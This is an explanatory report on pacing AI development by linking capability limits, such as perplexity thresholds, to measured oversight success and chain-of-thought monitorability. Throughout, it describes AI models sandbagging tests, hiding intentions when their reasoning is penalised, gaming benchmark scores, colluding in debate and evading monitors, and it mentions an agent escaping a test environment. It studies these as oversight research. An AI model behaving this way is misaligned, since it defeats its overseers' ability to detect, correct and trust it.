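**(1 + 10^((D − G + G ÷ n) ÷ 400))^(−n)**

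G is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and D is the final model's lead over that overseer in the game. Suppose G is 500 points and D is 300.

| Steps | Overseer's position in each step | Chance of success per step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 54.8% | 16.4% |

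Two oversight steps work better than one because each overseer faces an opponent much closer to its own capability. A third step narrows each gap further, but it adds another contest that the overseers have to win.

The best number of steps depends on the slopes. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gain more from general ability than the models they oversee, so the later overseers in a chain are relatively strong and the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the overseen models gain more. There, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but a single step is best for large gaps because overseers will probably lose any extra match.

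Engels and colleagues calculated the results in the first table assuming the best number of steps, so chaining can't improve them. They also treated the steps as independent, but acknowledge that in real oversight, errors in one step could compound in the next.

### The share of the gap recovered

An older measure concerns training. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team studied whether a weak model could teach a strong one to do a task well. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do, which they called the ceiling. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

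**gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)**

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. But students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a central part of training chatbots.

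The effect of a larger difference in size between supervisor and student depended on the task. In chess, students recovered over 40% of the performance gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. On language tasks, larger students recovered more of the performance gap. Moving up through models of intermediate size helped in chess but only slightly on language tasks. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) later found larger gains when the two models were closer in size, as in chess.

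The measure becomes unreliable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. In one comparison in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the supervisor scored 11.4% on a 500-question test and the ceiling was 19.6%. A sampling error of 1.6 points is normal for a test of that size and would change the share of the gap recovered by about 20 percentage points. A much larger test gave similar results in this case, but a regulator would need to require the larger test from the start.

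AI agents have since raised the score. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was within the noise. The agents also found ways to score well on the maths and coding tests without learning anything from the weak supervisor. A company required to recover 90% of the gap could probably do so without making its models easier to oversee.

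Using this share as a condition for pacing AI development has two further problems. Calculating it requires correct answers, which people won't have for tasks that only a superhuman model can do. It is also an average over many examples, so a student that recovers 97% of the gap could still behave dangerously in some cases.

### How often people catch errors

The overseers in the experiments above were AI models, but a pacing rule is meant to keep people in control. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

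Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so doubling everyone's time wouldn't necessarily double the success rate. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Confidence was a poor guide to success, because participants who missed a defect still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

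Checking facts is quicker, but people aren't especially good at that either. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They spent about 2.4 minutes on each sentence and were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater. The best result, 91.3%, came from giving people only the sentences on which the AI rater had low confidence, along with the evidence it had found but not its judgment. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped making a difference, and showing them the AI's judgment made them less accurate.

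Debate made people more accurate in another experiment, but still not reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate of up to 600 words between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure is below chance because the experiment deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs. Hearing from one model that argued for a single answer didn't help. Debate made some weaker AI judges more accurate and appeared to make others less accurate.

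These rates would look less alarming next to those for human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes trials in which scientific peer reviewers found only about a third of the major errors that experimenters had planted in papers. A lab that expects its staff to catch 90% of the serious errors in AI-run research is asking for much more than science normally achieves.

AI reviewers can find more errors, but they also miss some. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The experiment didn't count false alarms, so the system that found the most errors may also have produced the most false alarms for people to check.

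The same difficulty occurs in real work. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a proof-checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 mathematics preprints that OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions still held.

None of the human experiments gave the same reviewers work from a series of increasingly capable models, so there is no curve yet that relates human oversight to model capability. The closest result is from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos and caught 29% of the smallest planted errors, 41% of the medium ones and 55% of the largest. If stronger models make smaller errors, people will probably catch fewer of them, but small errors may also do less harm.

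### How a curve would become a rule

If such a curve existed, a regulator could choose a minimum success rate, read off the largest gap that still meets it, and forbid a company to go further. With straight lines like those of Engels and colleagues, the largest permitted gap for a minimum success rate p is:

**largest gap = (head start − 400 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p))) ÷ slope of the overseen side**

The head start is the overseer's lead in the game when the two sides have equal general ability. Suppose the example lab's newest trusted model has a head start of 500 points.

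| Minimum success rate | Largest gap, slope 0.5 | Largest gap, slope 1 | Largest gap, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 80% | 518 | 259 | 130 |
| 90% | 237 | 118 | 59 |
| 95% | None | None | None |

If the minimum were 95%, the overseer would have to be stronger than the model it oversees. With a minimum of 90% and a slope of 1, the lab could train a model up to 118 points stronger than its overseer and would then have to stop until it had a better overseer.

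The new model might become that better overseer. If both slopes are 1, the head start stays at 500 points and the lab can take another step of 118. But if the overseer's slope is only 0.5, the head start shrinks with each new model, so the second step can be only 59 points, the third about 30, and so on. The lab can then never advance more than 237 points in total, however many models it trains, unless it finds better methods of oversight. In the rule O ≥ f(C), O is the measured success rate against the next model and f(C) is the minimum success rate.

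The 90% minimum applies to each new model, so the risk of at least one failure grows with every model trained. The example lab trains four models a year, so the chance that it oversees all four successfully is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Engels and colleagues suggest calculating a "control half-life", the time until the chance of never having failed drops to 50%. At four models a year, the half-life is about 20 months for a success rate of 90% and 17 years for 99%. Even 99% looks low if one failure could mean losing control permanently.

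### Which tasks to use

The biggest difficulty is that success rates depend heavily on the task. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in a billing task and 8% in another task. If a rule required 70%, the example lab could meet it by testing its reviewers only on billing. A lab might have a good reason for choosing easy tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tests agents on problems with fixed benchmarks, partly because people are more likely to miss mistakes on tasks that are hard to supervise. That is sensible for an experiment, but a rule that excluded hard tasks would not test oversight where it is most likely to fail.

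Outside evaluators should therefore choose the tasks and keep them secret until the test. They should also require the worst result, rather than the average, to meet the minimum, because a model needs only one way to get past its overseers. The hardest task would then determine the pace of the whole company, so evaluators would have to show that failure on it could lead to serious harm.

General capability may also be the wrong measure to plot oversight success against. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine AI monitors on a signal that a 20-line program could detect every time. The monitors averaged only 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. More capable monitors did not do detectably better, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest link. But the same models were almost perfect once they were told what to compare, which suggests that better instructions can sometimes improve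 oversight much more than a stronger overseer can.

Two systems that look equally capable can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A limit based on general scores would not have accounted for this difference.

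### Games and real deployments

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a model prompted to play a villain may behave differently from one that wants to escape, and that many of the backdoors in their experiment would be obvious to a person. Real attacks can span many files and weeks of work. The Debate experiment also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, which helps the judge, but two advanced models could cooperate to deceive the judge.

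Experiments can also make reviewers unusually alert. Two thirds of the outputs in Dissanayake and colleagues' study contained a defect, hidden or visible. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct output came in between. The second group was too small for the exact figures to mean much, but attention plausibly fades quickly when nothing seems wrong. AI reviewers may have a similar weakness. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer told that errors were rare mostly skipped the checking. A lab could get more realistic detection rates by hiding a few faults in a lot of ordinary work, without telling reviewers when to expect them.

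A bigger worry is that the overseen model might hold back. If a model plays badly on purpose, its overseers win more often, the curve looks better than it should, and the rule permits a larger gap. Anthropic published a report in 2025, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites, under the title *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*. (To sandbag is to underperform deliberately.)

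Refusals can distort the results too. Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play Wargames, so Engels and colleagues left it out. If a company counted each refusal as a win for the overseer, the model that refused most often would appear easiest to control, even if someone could later train it to stop refusing. Engels and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models to behave adversarially, which they couldn't do because many of the models were proprietary. A company can fine-tune its own models this way, and a rule could require it to give outside evaluators the access to do the same.

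## Limits on perplexity tied to monitoring milestones

The ratings in those games depend on which models take part, so they would make an awkward scale for an industry-wide limit. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and requires no opponents. Companies would agree on perplexity limits and wouldn't pass each one until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. In the rule O ≥ f(C), perplexity would measure C and the quality of monitoring would measure O.

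### Two essays from OpenAI

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes a quiet panic among AI researchers the week the essay came out. METR had published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, and on 20 November news broke that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased Anthropic model. Pachocki published his essay two days later, at least partly in response.

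*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposal for developers to promise not to cross limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". The limits would hold until developers truly understood what their models were doing and had better tools for monitoring them, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors are usually AI models that read another model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Companies would also agree on common tests and ways to check each other's safety claims.

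On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this OpenAI policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want companies to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Later limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

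The two essays don't quite fit together, because Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but no point on the perplexity scale marks human ability. They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", but unlike an IQ score, which compares a person with other people, perplexity compares a model only with a piece of text.

Neither essay gives a value for the first limit. Constantin adds that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. But a limit is supposed to stop a company before such an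 incident happens.

### How to calculate perplexity

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

**loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n**

**perplexity = e^loss**

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, n is the number of tokens and ln is the natural logarithm. People also call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

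Suppose a text begins "The last train" and continues "leaves at midnight."

| Actual next token | Older model's probability | Newer model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| leaves | 25% | 30% |
| at | 80% | 90% |
| midnight | 40% | 50% |
| full stop | 50% | 60% |
| **Loss** | **0.80** | **0.63** |
| **Perplexity** | **2.24** | **1.87** |

A perplexity of 2.24 means that the older model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. Better predictions also allow better compression, because a computer can store predictable text in fewer bits. The four tokens would take up 22% less space with the newer model's predictions than with the older model's.

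Pachocki's case for the measure depends on this link. In his view, most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. Being able to follow a proof, for instance, helps in predicting its next line. If he is right, a company can't improve its pretraining much without lowering the loss.

Loss is also more practical to limit because a company can measure it throughout pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit. The company often can't run the usual tests of what a model can do until the model is finished.

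### OpenAI's published curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values. The perplexities below assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 |
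| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Losses did not fall steadily. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, despite being almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop to GPT-6.2 was very large. There is a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next model, which is still internal. Pachocki thinks a similarly rapid series of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

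Some of the curve's shape may come from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that it had little test text that the models hadn't seen in training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Ord has also objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov provides some evidence against this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured downloadable models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and the choice of text made little difference to his results.

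A smooth curve still wouldn't show where to put a limit. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI forecasts that the next set of capabilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and a regulator that set the first limit just above that range, at 0.71, would be relying on that forecast.

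### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is eager to work with OpenAI on shared measures, and he published Anthropic's loss curve.

Anthropic's published loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A perplexity limit that applied only at release would therefore not have covered the most capable model on the chart.

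Kaplan's first objection is that loss measures only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants, and none of that improvement lowers the loss. He compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these examples:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
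|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | – | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, which is a serious problem for a limit on loss alone. Pachocki's wording leaves room for "other measurements", but the limit would have to depend mostly on those whenever progress came from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's did between 2023 and late 2025.

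The second objection, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) attributes to Kaplan, is that a company could game the limit at almost no cost by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Third, he expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

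### Why the companies' numbers don't match

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, not the heights. A limit of 0.76 on OpenAI's scale would have no clear meaning at Anthropic.

Part of the difference comes from tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 200. One model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00, a difference about as large as that between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's newest models. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.20 for both.

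This problem can also arise within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change.

A shared scale therefore needs a shared test. Ivanov showed that this is feasible by adjusting for differences in tokenizers and using only text that had appeared after every model's training data ended, so that no model could have memorised it. For a pacing rule, an outside body could keep the text secret and run every company's models on it. It would have to replace the text regularly and check that the new text was as hard to predict as the old.

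### Making a model look worse

A perplexity limit would give a company a reason to keep its model's loss high, and Ivanov gives an absurd example of how it could do so. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but there is no limit on how capable it can be.

A lab could get around a limit with a less obvious trick. Suppose the example lab has a model with a loss of 0.70. It multiplies all the model's probabilities by 0.9 and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary. This raises the loss by about 0.1, to 0.80, and the lab can undo the change whenever it uses the model.

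An auditor could catch this trick by checking whether tokens appear as often as the model predicts. Tokens that the altered model gave a 45% chance would appear 50% of the time. A lab that trained on less of the kind of text in the test would be harder to catch. Its model really would be worse at predicting that text, but might be just as good at AI research. An auditor would need tests on many kinds of text, plus a measure of capability that didn't depend on predicting text.

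### Better algorithms

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' capabilities to better algorithms, although he thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and that outsiders tend to overestimate how many operations it used. A cap of 10²⁶ operations per model wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from training those models.

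Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss takes into account gains from better pretraining algorithms. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made this argument in response to Pachocki. Tenobrus wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for so much of the acceleration.

A loss limit could still lead to a software overhang. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Suppose the example lab stops at a loss of 0.76 for a year, and its researchers meanwhile discover how to reach 0.68. If the limit then moves to 0.72, the lab can get there in a single run. If the regulator removes the limit, the lab can go straight to 0.68 before anyone has experience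 monitoring models in between. Small steps between limits would reduce this risk, as would a cap on compute for experiments.

### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov estimated the effect of holding perplexity constant. He took 19 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. These two variables explained 90% of the variation in scores.

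At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without improvement in pretraining. At these rates, a lab that held its loss constant for two years would gain 13.8 points, slightly more than it would otherwise have gained in one year.

Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and that this slowdown might be worthwhile or even the right size. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, whose models can't be downloaded. Kaplan's figures suggest that these companies can do better at a fixed loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released eight months earlier, a rate of 15 points a year. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 within a year of each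 other, and o3 scored 22 points higher. These scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, and the examples date from a period when companies were making rapid gains by teaching models to reason. Even so, a company that could improve its models only through reinforcement learning would put far more effort into it, so 52% may well be too low.

### Support for the measure, and Anthropic's alternatives

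Ajeya Cotra of METR was very glad that OpenAI had published its figures. She called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible pacing schemes and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Anthropic did so within two weeks. Mowshowitz also wants every company to publish its scores, even if they aren't comparable between companies at first, because the change from one of a company's models to the next is already informative.

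Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but hadn't named a concrete alternative. In reply, Kaplan proposed keeping loss and also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work with Amodei's proposed waiting period. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

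The alternatives cover what loss misses after reinforcement learning, but each is harder to measure than loss. Lorica notes that many benchmarks of overall capability have become obsolete, while loss has held up remarkably well. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was very uncertain, and a model could deliberately underperform on a test of its ability to evade monitoring.

Of the three, the ability to evade monitoring is the most useful for a pacing rule because it directly affects oversight, whereas a model can get much better at chemistry without becoming harder to monitor. In September Anthropic had also proposed that the public track how well people oversee AI agents' actions. Using both measures would show how well monitoring works against current models and how difficult a model could make it.

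### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI has the most developed measure for the oversight side of the rule. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from the agent's internal state, usually its chain of thought. The chain of thought has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to understand it.

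A model that multiplies large numbers may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that also knows this can still follow the calculation. Guan and colleagues therefore don't require a model's text to be a complete record of its reasoning, which would also be hard or impossible to check.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor notices the effect on the model.
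- In a process test, the monitor has to work out how the model reached its answer, for example on a competition maths problem.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to recognise something about the result, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task that it couldn't complete honestly.

The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

**g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of innocent cases it clears**

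A monitor that catches 80% of the misbehaviour and clears 90% of the innocent cases scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that decides each case by coin toss scores 0.25. This score is better than plain accuracy because when only 1% of cases involve misbehaviour, a monitor can be 99% accurate without flagging anything.

Intervention tests need to adjust for how often the model would give the same answer without the intervention. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 20% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint accounts for only two thirds of the wrong answers given with it, so it would be unfair to expect the monitor to attribute all of them to the hint.

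The 2025 results were fairly encouraging. Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better with the chain of thought than with a model's actions alone, and that most frontier models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability at the scale companies then used. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents the work as a way to track monitorability as companies scale up both stages of training and the time models spend reasoning.

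### When a falling score is only noise

In one test, a hint encouraged the model to sandbag by giving a wrong answer, and the monitor appeared to detect the sandbagging less and less often over a reinforcement learning run. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan and colleagues traced the apparent drop to noise.

For each problem, the researchers sampled 30 answers with the hint and 30 without, and kept the problem if wrong answers were more common with the hint. But even if a hint has no effect, wrong answers will be more common with it about half the time by chance. As the model stopped responding to the hints, a larger share of the remaining problems had been kept by chance, and the monitor was penalized for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened.

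Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a hint had a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600 of the run, fewer than 10% of the problems passed the check for a clear effect, so they no longer report a score for that part of the run.

If a gate had used the old method, a false drop could have halted a company for months. The new method gives no score in this case, so the rule has to specify how to treat a missing score. If it counts as a pass, a company could benefit from tests that don't work on its models. If it counts as a failure, a company could be stuck because its model no longer does what the test was designed to detect. The best solution is probably to require a replacement test before the company may continue.

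OpenAI has published results for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and has promised to include similar results in its reports on future reasoning models as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. A pacing rule would need a firmer commitment, since the results matter most if monitoring starts to fail.

### Why Pachocki expects monitoring to weaken

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. The company rewards models for the results of their reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training doesn't directly encourage them to hide bad ideas. It hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from this kind of pressure.

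In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers penalised a model for "bad thoughts". Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the model hid its intentions.

By September 2026, OpenAI's evaluations indicated that its ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Pachocki gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI models and with the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise much of that communication, which blurs the line around the reasoning it wants to leave alone.
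- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning.

He hopes that new training methods could restore some monitorability, and that monitors with access to a model's internal activity could supplement those that read its reasoning. Current interpretability tools aren't reliable enough to replace the monitors that read reasoning. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general.

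Pachocki's essay gives no scores, so it's hard to tell how large the decline is or how much each reason contributes. The decline may be consistent with the 2025 results, which came from earlier models in simpler settings.

### Lower loss and unwritten reasoning

The third reason links both halves of OpenAI's proposal. If lower loss makes a model more capable without written reasoning, progress that raises C also reduces O.

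Perplexity is plausibly connected to monitoring. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Perplexity therefore measures something the model can do without writing out its thoughts, which a chain-of-thought monitor can't see.

Suppose a plan to sabotage an experiment takes eight steps of thought. If the example lab's current model can manage only three steps before it has to write something down, it must write at least two intermediate results, and a monitor has two chances to notice the plan. If the next model can manage eight, it can form the whole plan without writing anything down. The monitor would then have to catch the sabotage from the model's actions.

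*Monitoring Monitorability* provides some experimental support. Guan and colleagues compared larger models that reasoned briefly with smaller, about equally capable models that reasoned at length. The smaller ones were easier to monitor but used more computing power to reach an answer. Anthropic's interpretability team has also noticed that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Together with Pachocki's observation, these findings are reasonable evidence for the direction of the effect. They don't establish its size, such as how much less monitorable a company's models become when their loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76, and a regulator would need something like that to set f.

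This also complicates Kaplan's fear that a perplexity limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, and so toward methods more likely to produce misaligned models. When a model improves by reasoning for longer in writing, the extra ability is the part monitors are most likely to see. A limit might therefore lead to models that misbehave more often but are also caught more often. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the misbehaviour is, and on whether reinforcement learning also teaches models to manipulate their reasoning, as Pachocki's second reason suggests.

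A company could use the same trade-off to pass a monitoring test honestly. It could leave its pretrained model unchanged and have its agents write out more of their reasoning, which would make them slower and more expensive but keep people better informed. OpenAI's proposal therefore gives companies a reason to prefer models that people can monitor, which is one of its more attractive effects.

### What a milestone would have to state

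OpenAI hasn't named a threshold for perplexity or for monitorability. A usable milestone would need both, and a single g-mean² score wouldn't be enough to define the monitorability threshold.

Suppose the example lab's agents produce ten million records per model, of which 100 show sabotage. A monitor that catches 99% of the sabotage and clears 99% of the innocent records gets a high score of 0.98, but it also raises about 100,000 false alarms. At six minutes each, people would need 10,000 hours to check them. Another monitor with the same score might catch 98% of the sabotage and raise no false alarms. The milestone should therefore set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms.

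It should also specify the monitor and what the monitor may see, because a monitor that reads only the chain of thought and one that also sees every action will get different scores for the same model. A schedule for the example lab could look like this:

| Loss the lab may not go below (invented figures) | What it must show before going further |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | A monitor that reads written reasoning and actions catches 95% of staged sabotage, with at most one false alarm per 10,000 records |
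| 0.72 | The same, against a version of the model that evaluators have trained to evade monitors |
| 0.68 | The same, when the model writes no reasoning at all |

With one false alarm per 10,000 records, the lab's staff would have to check about 1,000 alarms per model, which is 100 hours of work. The last row would probably require monitors that read a model's internal activity.

Each row should apply to every type of sabotage separately, so that a good average can't hide a weakness. If the monitor misses none of the staged cases, evaluators need at least 59 of each type to demonstrate a 95% catch rate with 95% confidence, and 299 to demonstrate a 99% catch rate. Evaluators could manage that, but they would have to keep their tests private. OpenAI has published most of the datasets in its suite, and a company could train its model to reveal its intentions only in those tests.

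Choosing which model to test is harder, because the next model doesn't exist until the lab passes the limit. The lab could train slightly past 0.76, say to 0.75, then put the resulting model through reinforcement learning in an isolated environment and repeat the tests before continuing. The rule would have to allow this explicitly, and the lab would have to keep the model out of AI research until it passed the tests.

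Reinforcement learning after the test would need a separate rule. The lab could pass the milestone and then train the same model for another six months, during which the model's loss would stay constant while its ability to evade monitors grew. Repeating the tests each time overall capability rose by a fixed amount would address this, with Kaplan's measures used to track capability where loss does not reflect it.

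Finally, the agreement would have to specify who can change a milestone. Altman and Brockman want limits to evolve, which is sensible if monitoring improves. But if chain-of-thought monitoring keeps getting weaker and nothing replaces it, a company could remain at 0.76 for years while its competitors pressed to lower the required catch rate. If the companies set the limits themselves, they could then relax the test together without breaking the agreement.

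## Stopping on auditors' and companies' judgement

There are no agreed thresholds for perplexity or monitorability yet, but a pacing rule could work without them. People would weigh all the evidence about a model and decide whether its developer may continue. In autumn 2026, companies made their three best-known decisions to stop or delay work in roughly this way, except that each company judged its own case.

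### How a safety case would set the pace

The most developed version of this idea uses safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have required them from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Westover, who opposes the idea for now, describes how safety-case-based pacing would work for AI:

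1. A company that wants to deploy a model argues that the model won't cause harm or escape human control.
2. Outside auditors examine the argument.
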